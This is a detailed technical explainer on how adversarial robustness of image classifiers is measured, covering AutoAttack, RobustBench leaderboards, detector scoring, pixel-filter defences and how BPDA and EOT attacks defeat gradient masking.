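| Model A | 0, 9, 9, 10, 11 | 80% | 0% | 9 | 7.8 |
| Model B | 0, 3, 6, 20, 25 | 40% | 40% | 6 | 10.8 |

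Model A is better at the standard budget and by the median, while model B is better at 12 steps and by the mean, and both rankings are valid. Training a model to resist changes of 8 steps may well produce distances like model A's, which lie just beyond the tested budget.

The mean distance equals the area under the curve, so a ranking by area favours model B. Like accuracy under attack, each distance found by an attack is an upper limit, because a smaller harmful change may exist, so the whole curve is an upper limit on the true one. A certified radius is a lower limit on the distance, and certified accuracies at several radii, such as those of Cohen and colleagues, give a lower limit on the true curve.

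### Measuring how good an attack is

The area also offers a way to compare attacks. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest harmful change that any attack in their collection found, and they treat these distances as the result of a best possible attack. The optimality of a real attack on one model is

(c × ε₀ − area for this attack) / (c × ε₀ − area for the best attack)

where c is the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack has broken every image. An attack that always finds the smallest known change scores 100%, and one that finds nothing up to ε₀ scores 0%.

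For model A, c × ε₀ is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8. If the distances in the table are the best known and another attack needs 10 steps instead of 9 on one image, that attack has an area of 8.0 and an optimality of (8.8 − 8.0)/(8.8 − 7.8), or 80%. The same extra step on one image of model B would leave an optimality of 98%, because model B's distances are larger.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a smaller selection on four ImageNet models. They limited every attack to 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query, and averaged optimality over the models. Under L∞ on CIFAR-10, two versions of Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%. FGSM scored 62.9% because its perturbations were much larger than necessary, although it fooled the models on 97.6% of the images when perturbation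 size was unlimited. No attack scored 100% under any norm, which supports combining attacks.

Implementations of the same attack also differed widely. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original Auto-PGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in ART, a popular software library, scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to ART's default of five random starting points instead of one, which used up the attack's queries before it had tried smaller perturbation budgets. Readers therefore can't fully judge a result reported as "Auto-PGD" without knowing the code and settings.

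Optimality favours attacks that work well within 2,000 queries, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack was designed to use many more. It also depends on which attacks are in the collection. If a defence masks its gradients and every attack in the collection fails in the same way, the attacks can all score close to 100%.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used the same measure to build combinations of attacks. They started with seven minimum-distance attacks, some with extra random starts or target classes. A greedy algorithm repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack would raise average optimality most per query, and stopped at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They built the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 held-out models, with 1,000 images per model. The table compares the 12,000-query combinations with AutoAttack on the held-out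 models.

| Norm | Models where optimality was at least as high | Models where accuracy at the standard budget was at least as low | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The combinations were clearly stronger than AutoAttack under L2, but AutoAttack was slightly stronger under L∞ at the standard budgets, which most published scores use. In that setting it also used fewer queries, between 192 and 6,691 per image. The optimality comparison is a little unfair to AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten budgets per model and join the results with straight lines, which can lie above the true curve. This may explain part of the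 difference in average optimality under L∞, which was about 99.6% for the combinations and 99.2% for AutoAttack.

Scionis and colleagues also found that some models' accuracy curves cross as the attack budget grows. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, a model adversarially trained for L∞ had 70.3% accuracy at the standard budget of 0.5, compared with 58.9% for one adversarially trained for three norms at once. At larger budgets the second model was more accurate, and the area under its curve was slightly larger. Across the ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. Some of these moves may mean little, because the order largely follows clean accuracy at very small budgets, and most models have close to zero accuracy at very large ones. Under L∞, they saw only one pair of models change order beyond the standard budget.

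One paper proposes ranking defences by the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget, so that nobody has to choose a single budget. But this area also gives weight to budgets that may not matter to the user and, as the paper acknowledges, doesn't show whether a model is strong against small changes or large ones. The paper also acknowledges that its collection of attacks contains only white-box gradient attacks, which makes the collection unreliable for testing defences that hide their gradients.

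### Scoring a detector

A defence that can reject an image can give it a correct label, a wrong label or no label. The usual aim is to avoid acting on a wrong label, so an attacked image counts as safe if the defence rejects it or classifies it correctly. The attack succeeds only if the detector accepts the changed image and the classifier mislabels it.

Suppose a detector and classifier produce these results on 1,000 images:

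| | Accepted, correct | Rejected | Accepted, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 860 | 50 | 90 |
| Attacked images | 400 | 300 | 300 |

If a system under attack labels 40% of images correctly and rejects another 30%, its share of safe images is 70%. That figure means little by itself, because a detector that rejects every image would score 100%. The developer must also report the share of clean images that the detector rejects, which is 5% in this example. Most detectors have an adjustable threshold, and making it stricter raises both figures. A result of 80% safe images and 20% false rejections could come from the same detector at a different threshold, so a fair comparison of two detectors sets them to the same false rejection rate.

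An attacker may also want the system to reject an input. For example, someone could shut a colleague out of a building by making the face recognition system reject the colleague's picture. The safe share counts this rejection as a success for the defence. Where rejections are harmful, the developer needs to run a second attack that tries to cause them, and score it separately.

Randomised smoothing has the same problem, since it abstains when no label has a clear majority. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 noisy copies per picture, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. They warn that an attacker can make it abstain often, even with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. An abstention counts as a failure in their certified accuracy but as a success in a detector's safe share, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

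## How do AutoAttack and RobustBench produce a score?

Two developers who both report "robust accuracy at 8/255" may have used different attacks, step sizes and test images, and a weaker attack gives a higher score. AutoAttack removes most of this freedom by fixing the attacks and their settings. RobustBench fixes the perturbation budgets, the test images and the kinds of model that can be submitted.

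Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They blamed many inflated scores on badly chosen step sizes, unsuitable losses and a reliance on PGD alone, so they wanted a varied test that leaves the user nothing to tune. It has four parts:

| Attack | What it looks for | Length |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | any wrong label, within the budget | 1 run of 100 steps |
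| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | a chosen wrong label, within the budget | 9 targets, 100 steps each |
| Targeted FAB | the smallest change that gives a chosen wrong label | 9 targets, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | any wrong label, without gradients | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

An image that is still classified correctly after all four attacks has been through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

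### How APGD chooses its step size

Auto-PGD, or APGD, is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with long steps to explore the allowed region and shortens them when progress stalls. The first step has length 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, so at a budget of 8/255 it can move a pixel from 8 levels below its original value to 8 above.

APGD reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, they come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

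- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The highest loss found so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD did not halve the step size there.

The first rule keeps the step size the same only if at least 17 of the first 22 steps raise the loss. The second rule detects an attack that is cycling. Suppose the loss rises from 1.0 to 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, falls back to 1.0, and then repeats. Three in four steps raise the loss, which satisfies the first rule, but the highest loss stays at 1.3.

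After each halving, APGD returns to the picture with the highest loss so far and searches around it in smaller steps. Eight halvings would reduce a step of 16 brightness levels to a sixteenth of a level. Each move also has some momentum, because it combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with ordinary PGD on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best general-purpose version of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss lowered this to 48.53%, so the choice of loss mattered much more than the step size rule. APGD did worse than PGD mainly on models where PGD worked best with an extreme step of 2ε. Croce and Hein suggest that these defences had made the gradients misleading, and that the long steps worked because they amounted to a partly random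 search.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

A developer can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish by multiplying all the logits by 1,000, which changes no labels. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss prevents this by dividing one gap between logits by another:

DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_w is the largest logit among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest of all the logits. For the cat picture with logits 2, 1 and 0, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 gives −1,000/2,000, which is still −0.5. This scaling doesn't change the loss for any picture, so the slopes stay the same too. Adding a constant to all the logits also has no effect, because it cancels in both differences.

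Like the logit margin, the loss is positive only when the predicted label is wrong. The denominator has to use the third-highest logit. With the second-highest, the top and bottom of the fraction would be the same gap for any correctly classified picture, so the loss would be −1 whatever the attacker did.

The same problem would arise in a targeted attack if the target happened to be the third-ranked class. The targeted version therefore uses a slightly different denominator:

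targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − ½(z₃ + z₄))

where z_t is the target's logit. If the cat picture also has a "frog" logit of −1 and the target is "ship", the loss is −2/2.5 = −0.8, and it changes as the attacker raises the ship logit.

Carlini and Wagner's logit margin, the numerator of the untargeted DLR loss, usually works about as well as DLR. But on one model it left accuracy 21 points higher than DLR did, and it never beat DLR by more than 5 points, so DLR's advantage is that it fails less badly. DLR doesn't help when a network's output jumps abruptly, because rescaling can't make those gradients informative.

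Targeting one wrong class at a time also makes APGD stronger. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted APGD reduced accuracy more than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 models, in one case to 35.93% instead of 48.41%. Part of this difference may come from extra computation, because the targeted attack ran nine times per image and the untargeted one ran five times.

### Why AutoAttack includes FAB and Square Attack

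FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change to an image that causes an error and, like DeepFool, uses linear approximations of the decision boundary. AutoAttack counts the attack as a success if the change fits within the budget. The untargeted version computes the gradient of every class's logit at each step, which takes too much time and memory with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The targeted version needs only the boundary between the correct class and one target class. FAB uses the gradients of the logits rather than of a loss, and can work on some models where the gradient of a loss gives no useful direction.

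Square Attack uses no gradients at all, so it can succeed where the other three fail together.

The 2020 tests show why this variety is useful. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four CIFAR-10 models under each of the four attacks and under all four combined. The last column gives the accuracy the developers had reported.

| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
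|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's adversarial training | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| A replacement for the usual training loss | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On Mądry's model, the three gradient attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy. On the other three models, relying on the wrong single attack would have overestimated robustness by tens of points. FAB broke no images of the k-winners-take-all model, so accuracy stayed at its clean value of 79.28%. Targeted APGD with DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks. Across all the deterministic models tested, it was never more than 12 points behind the best single attack, while cross-entropy APGD was up to 89 points behind.

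### From four attacks to one percentage

AutoAttack runs the attacks in order and drops each image once an attack has broken it. A small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, the RobustBench team, shows the arithmetic. They took 50 CIFAR-10 pictures and ran a shortened version with only two attacks:

| Stage | Pictures tested | Broken | Still correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 50 | – | 46 | 92% |
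| APGD with cross-entropy | 46 | 19 | 27 | 54% |
| APGD with DLR | 27 | 1 | 26 | 52% |

The second attack broke only one image, but it might have broken many of the other 19 if it had run first. The number of images each attack breaks in such a log therefore does not measure its strength.

The same model scores 59.53% on RobustBench, which runs the full AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images. A stronger attack can't raise accuracy on the same images, so the higher score must come from the choice of images. In a sample of 50, each image counts for two percentage points, so a slightly harder batch can easily lower the score by seven.

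### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most from leading conferences. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, it gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The remaining model scored 52.84% under AutoAttack, compared with a reported 52.81%. Its developers had used 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD variant, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

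Some of the differences had causes other than a weak attack. Some developers had used only part of the test set, and Croce and Hein had to retrain some models themselves. This could explain a gap of a point or two, but not one of 30 points. The ranking of the defences also changed, as several that their developers had claimed were the most robust turned out to be much weaker than Mądry's model from two years earlier.

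### Which models RobustBench accepts

Croce and his co-authors built RobustBench on this test later in 2020. A standard attack gives meaningful scores only for models it can attack properly, so Croce and colleagues set three conditions for entry:

1. The model must in general have non-zero gradients. Without them, most of AutoAttack has nothing to follow. An evaluator could use BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function when computing gradients, but somebody has to choose a suitable substitute for each defence, and that is hard to standardise.
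2. The model must be deterministic. Randomness makes gradients noisy, and averaging them over many runs may not be enough to fix this. It also complicates the definition of robust accuracy, because the model may label the same picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
3. The model must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Some defences solve a small search problem for every picture, and an attacker would have to compute gradients through the whole search, which is difficult or extremely expensive. Evaluators usually need losses designed by hand for such defences.

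These conditions exclude many filters and purifiers. A filter that rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 fails the first condition because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A purifier that adds fresh noise to each picture fails the second, and one that searches for the most similar natural image fails the third. A fixed blur could qualify because it is deterministic and has useful gradients.

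Croce and colleagues argue that excluded defences that lack a proof of robustness often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge that the conditions may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if someone develops a reliable standard test. Readers therefore can't infer how well a purifier works from its absence from the leaderboard.

Developers must also have a public paper and share the trained model with the RobustBench team, which runs the evaluation itself. The team may temporarily list a model it hasn't received, using the developers' own AutoAttack result, but marks it as unverified.

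### How to read the leaderboard

Each L∞ or L2 leaderboard has two columns for robust accuracy. "AutoAttack robust accuracy" is the result of the standard test. "Best known robust accuracy" is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation, which makes it the closest known upper limit on the true value. The leaderboard ranks models by this figure.

Another column flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable. AutoAttack raises a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points (20 images on the CIFAR-10 test set) after the gradient attacks have finished. Such a drop is a sign of gradient masking. About a third of the CIFAR-10 L∞ entries, mostly older ones, have "Unknown" in this column.

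The remaining columns give clean accuracy, the architecture, where the paper appeared and whether the developers used extra training data. The use of generated images is usually recorded only in a note under the title, although they can affect the comparison as much as real ones.

A model from a scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L∞ leaderboard on 2 April 2026 and was still first on 22 May. The table shows it with the leaders of the other main leaderboards that spring, including RobustBench's for CIFAR-100.

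| Images and budget | Leader's architecture | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Mądry's 2018 model ranked 79th on the first of these leaderboards, with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The best robust accuracy among CIFAR-10 entries was 59.53% in 2019, 65.87% in 2020, 66.56% in 2021, 71.07% in 2023 and 73.71% in 2024. An ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy had 0% robust accuracy. The leaderboard has no entries from after 2024, so it may no longer show the best results achieved.

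Small differences in rank may mean little. The top two ImageNet models score 59.68% and 59.56%. Croce and colleagues use 5,000 images for this test, so the gap is six images. The sampling error of each score is about 0.7 percentage points.

Readers also need a reference point for the clean accuracy column. Bunzel found that the ten most robust CIFAR-10 L∞ models had an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary classifier he listed, so they made more than twelve times as many errors on unmodified pictures. Some of this gap comes from differences in architecture. Across all the L∞ models, the average gap was 12.01 points against the best ordinary classifier, but 7.59 points when he matched architectures as closely as he could.

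### Three scores that stronger attacks lowered

*MeanSparse* (2024) proposes a small addition to adversarially trained networks that removes small variations in their internal values around the averages. For example, if a value averages 1.0 and the threshold is 0.2, both 1.1 and 0.9 become 1.0, while 1.3 stays the same. This is meant to leave fewer variations for an attacker to exploit. However, the operation's output is constant within the threshold, so its gradient there is zero.

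Adding this to Bartoldson's model raised its AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would have put it first. An evaluation that used APGD with BPDA then reduced the score to 73.10%. The same thing happened with the other CIFAR versions:

| Original network | Score without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
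| CIFAR-10, L∞, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every row, the apparent gain turned into a small loss. This removes the evidence that MeanSparse helps, but it doesn't prove that MeanSparse makes networks less robust, because the original networks did not face an attack designed for them. The reliability flag did not trigger for the CIFAR-10 L∞ models, presumably because Square Attack also failed to find the adversarial examples that the other attacks missed.

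In July 2026, Bunzel still cited the uncorrected figure of 75.28% when he called MeanSparse the most robust CIFAR-10 model. RobustBench had listed the lower figure by April, but he used the AutoAttack column.

The second correction concerns a model with a neural-ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. Its developers built it on an existing adversarially trained network whose robust accuracy was 66.56%. The new model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack and ranked fourth. An evaluator then ran APGD on the original network and tested the resulting images on the new one. Combined with AutoAttack, this transfer attack reduced the new model's accuracy to 64.20%, and it fell to 16th place. Here, too, the modified network finally scored lower than the original, but this time RobustBench had flagged the AutoAttack result.

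The k-winners-take-all model, the last row of the 2020 table, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer has the values 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0 and keeps one. Its output is (5.0, 0, 0), but if a tiny change to the picture raises the second value to 5.1, the output becomes (0, 5.1, 0). Gradients can't predict such jumps. AutoAttack reduced the model's robust accuracy from the 52.4% its developers reported to 18.50%, and Square Attack caused much of that drop. The extra runs of Square Attack and APGD mentioned earlier then reduced it to 7.40%. Croce and colleagues introduced the reliability flag because of this case.

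### Can defences become fitted to the test?

Of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 L∞ models on the leaderboard, 16 have a best known accuracy below their AutoAttack score. Eleven of these are standard network designs with adversarial training, and none of them lost more than 0.13 points. The other five, which include two versions of MeanSparse, contain an unusual component or combine several networks, and they lost between 0.37 and 11.10 points. AutoAttack seems to be accurate for the standard designs that make up most of the leaderboard, but much less accurate for models with new kinds of components.

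That is a problem because developers can also optimise for a fixed test. Suppose a developer trains 20 variants of a defence, all with a true robust accuracy of 60%, and AutoAttack overestimates that accuracy by 0 to 3 points. If the developer keeps the highest-scoring variant, the published figure will be 63%, and the chosen model will be the one AutoAttack overestimates most, even if nobody cheated. Croce and colleagues raise this risk themselves and invite adaptive attacks on the listed models partly to counter it.

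It is hard to tell how often this happens. MeanSparse and the neural-ODE model fit the pattern, but a new component can also defeat AutoAttack by accident. The k-winners-take-all model, for example, appeared before AutoAttack, so its developers can't have tuned it to the test.

The safeguard also depends on volunteers. RobustML, an earlier project, relied entirely on evaluations from outside researchers and, according to Croce and colleagues, received too few to stay up to date. On RobustBench, 82 of the 98 models have the same figure in both columns. Researchers may have tried stronger attacks on some of these models without success, and may not have tried any on the others.

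A fixed test is still much better than letting each developer choose the attack, because many reported scores fell in 2020. It is particularly useful for comparing two adversarially trained networks of standard design, provided the gap between their scores is larger than the sampling error. For a model with a new component, the AutoAttack score is only a starting point. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and the MeanSparse result shows that even a model without a warning flag may need an attack designed for it.

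## Why do pixel filters look strong until the attacker takes them into account?

AutoAttack is least reliable on models with unusual components, and a common example is a filter in front of the classifier. Many filters have zero or misleading gradients, so a standard gradient attack can fail even when a small change to the image would make the classifier mislabel it.

### What the filters do to pixels

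| Filter | How it changes a picture |
|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | rounds each value to the nearest of a few levels |
| Median filter | replaces each value with the median of the values around it |
| Bilateral filter | replaces each value with an average of the values around it, in which similar values count for more |
| JPEG compression | describes each 8 × 8 block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds their strengths, usually most coarsely for the finest patterns |
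| Total-variation minimisation | drops random pixels and rebuilds the picture with small differences between neighbours |
| Pixel deflection | replaces randomly chosen pixels with others from nearby, then smooths the result |
| PixelDefend | replaces each value with a likelier one, according to a generative model |

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 110 and its neighbours have 100, 101, 102 and 200, where the 200 belongs to a bright object beside it. A plain average of the five is 122.6, which smears the object's edge. The median is 102. The bilateral filter computes

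output = (1/W) × sum over neighbours q of [ value of q × G(distance to q) × G(difference in value) ]

where each G is a bell curve and W makes the weights add up to 1. If we ignore distance and give the second bell curve a standard deviation of 10, the bright neighbour gets almost no weight and the output is 104. Both filters remove most of the pixel's deviation and keep the edge.

Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values. The row 100, 100, 108, 100 has a total variation of 16, and lowering the 108 to 100 reduces it to zero. A blank picture would have the lowest total variation, so the method also penalises large departures from the pixels it kept.

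*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) uses PixelCNN, a model that processes a picture row by row and predicts each value from the ones before it. PixelDefend goes through the picture in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it replaces each value with the most probable one, according to PixelCNN, within 16 steps of the value it received, so an input of 134 can become anything from 118 to 150. If an attacker has moved that value by 8 steps, the new value may be as far as 24 steps from the original.

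### Is a perturbation fragile noise?

Most of these filters rest on the intuition that an attacker's perturbation is a pattern of fine noise that small changes easily disrupt, while the content of a photograph survives them. Slight smoothing or rounding should then destroy the attack and leave the picture largely intact. This idea is still current. *Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* describes attacks as introducing subtle, high-frequency perturbations, meaning changes that vary quickly from one pixel to the next.

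Song and colleagues' PixelCNN, trained only on clean pictures, gave CIFAR-10 pictures systematically lower probabilities after an attack. But a picture can be improbable without being adversarial. Random noise of up to 8 brightness steps also lowered the probabilities, and an ordinary network still labelled 87% of the noisy pictures correctly.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined Defense-GAN, a purifier that replaces each picture with a similar one from a generative network. They found pictures that the network could produce but the classifier mislabelled. Even a perfect version of this purifier would leave such pictures unchanged.

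Another test is to compare different attacks on the same filter. Besides PixelDefend, Song and colleagues tested feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colour levels and then applies a median filter. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Attack | No filter | Feature squeezing | PixelDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 84 | 85 |
| DeepFool | 6 | 75 | 80 |
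| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 78 | 78 |
| Repeated sign steps | 0 | 0 | 46 |

Feature squeezing looks excellent against DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but useless against repeated sign steps. This is probably because DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest harmful change and stop just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can push the picture back. Repeated sign steps use the full change allowed and end up further past the boundary. An attacker using either of the first two methods can avoid this weakness by also going further.

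The perturbation doesn't have to be fine-grained either. Raju and Lipasti built blurring into a road sign classifier, then attacked it with simulated stickers whose patterns contained only broad, smooth variations. This raised the success rate for the easiest target from 47.5% to 75% against the network with a 5 × 5 filter. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes AdvDrop, an attack that, instead of adding a pattern, removes details the classifier relies on but people don't notice, and a smoothing filter can't restore them.

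### A rounding filter worked by hand

Suppose a filter rounds every pixel value on the 0 to 1 scale to the nearest multiple of 0.1, and an attacker has the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. The attacker can move a value of 0.50 anywhere between 0.469 and 0.531, and the filter still returns 0.5. The filter also rounds 0.54 to 0.5, but the attacker can push that value past the rounding threshold at 0.55. The filter then returns 0.6, enlarging a change of at most 0.031 to 0.1.

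Against a linear classifier, rounding brightness values doesn't weaken the attack on average, because the attacker can change fewer values but each change is larger. If the values are evenly spread, the attacker can push about 31% of them across a rounding threshold in any chosen direction. On a CIFAR image, that is about 964 of the 3,072 values, and each moves by 0.1, for a total of about 96. Without the filter, the attacker could move all 3,072 values by 0.031, which also totals about 96.

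Rounding can help or hurt, depending on the picture. The three-value classifier from earlier has weights 2, −1 and 0.5 and an offset of −0.4, and it answers "cat" when the score is positive. For the picture (0.47, 0.54, 0.24), the score is 0.12. The attacker can lower it by at most 3.5 × 0.0314, or 0.11, so the label is safe without a filter. The filter rounds the picture to (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), which raises the score to 0.2 and makes the label look safer. But the attacker can now change the rounded values to (0.4, 0.6, 0.2), which lowers the score to −0.1 and changes the label to "dog".

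Rounding protects pixels whose values lie far from the rounding thresholds. Most MNIST pixels are almost pure black or white, so if a filter rounds every value to 0 or 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can't change their rounded values. Photographs have many intermediate values, so they don't get this benefit.

### Three kinds of obscured gradient

A rounding filter's output is constant between thresholds, so its slope there is zero. Software computes the input gradient by multiplying the classifier's slopes by the filter's slopes, which gives zero for every pixel. Ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) then stays at its random starting point and succeeds only if that point happens to be adversarial.

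This is gradient masking caused by the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues call it "obfuscated gradients", to distinguish it from cases where a network learns to have unhelpful gradients during training. They describe three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because a step such as rounding has no useful slope. Numerical errors can have the same effect.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices, as pixel deflection does. A direction that works for one random choice may fail for the next.
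- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise in very long computations. If each of 100 steps halves the slope, about 10^−30 of it is left. PixelDefend is at risk because it makes its 3,072 choices for a CIFAR image one after another.

One defence can have several of these problems. Total-variation minimisation, for example, makes random choices and also lacks a usable slope.

If a defence is random, an attacker can average gradients over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If a purifier runs a long computation, the attacker can sometimes avoid its gradient by searching only among pictures that the purifier would leave unchanged. Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for defences that shatter gradients.

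### How BPDA gets past the rounding filter

BPDA runs the real defence forwards but uses a smooth substitute when computing gradients. For a filter, the simplest substitute is a function that returns its input unchanged and so has a slope of 1. This is a reasonable choice because a good filter returns nearly the same picture as it receives. The attack then works as follows:

1. Run the real filter on the current picture and pass the result to the classifier.
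2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the filtered picture.
3. Apply those slopes to the unfiltered picture, as if the filter had changed nothing.
4. Take a PGD step, with the usual projection and clipping, and repeat.

If f is the classifier and g is the filter, the attacker approximates the gradient of f(g(x)) at x by the gradient of f at g(x). The table shows a run on the three-value picture with steps of 0.015.

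| Stage | Attacked picture | What the classifier receives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.47, 0.54, 0.24) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| Step 1 | (0.455, 0.555, 0.225) | (0.5, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.1 |
| Step 2 | (0.44, 0.57, 0.21) | (0.4, 0.6, 0.2) | −0.1 |

Each value has moved by 0.03, which is within the budget. With steps of 0.005, the first would have changed nothing after rounding, but BPDA would have kept moving in the same direction because its slopes come from the classifier and aren't zero.

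The attacker needs the real filter on the forward pass because the label depends on the filtered picture. An attacker who tracked only the bare classifier's score here would see it stay above zero and report that the attack had failed. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute on both the forward and backward passes did not work at all against PixelDefend, and was many times less effective than BPDA against another defence, thermometer encoding.

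Thermometer encoding replaces each value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A function that returns its input can't approximate this encoding, because the encoding turns one number into ten. Athalye and colleagues instead replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual slope. The slope only has to resemble the jump. Its gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack, but they still tend to lead towards an adversarial example.

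### Nine defences from one conference

To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers reported breaking six of these completely, though some of the six kept a few per cent accuracy. They broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

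The table compares the accuracy that developers reported under attack with what Athalye and colleagues measured for the defences that change the input.

| Defence | Images | Reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest of five input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
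| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

The CIFAR-10 rows use an L∞ budget of 0.031. The five input transformations, tested on ImageNet, were cropping with rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, total-variation minimisation and quilting, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean ones. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against cropping and BPDA against bit-depth reduction and JPEG. They combined the two methods against total-variation minimisation and quilting because both are random and non-differentiable. In every case, the classifier gave the wrong label that the attackers had chosen at random.

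Song and colleagues, who developed PixelDefend, had tried to attack the whole system by computing gradients through every step of the purification, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original pictures unchanged. Producing 100 attacked pictures took about ten hours, and none fooled PixelDefend. The developers also argued that a perturbation was unlikely to fool both the generative model and the classifier, because they had trained the two separately. They took this as evidence that such adversarial examples are hard to find in general, but promised to publish their code and invited others to attack it.

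With BPDA, the attacker no longer had to compute the vanishing gradients. The attack also succeeds whenever the classifier mislabels the picture PixelDefend returns, even if PixelCNN rates the attacker's picture as unlikely. Athalye and colleagues used a closely related model, PixelCNN++, instead of PixelCNN, so the 9% might differ slightly for the system that Song and colleagues tested, but the change of model is unlikely to explain the fall from 46%.

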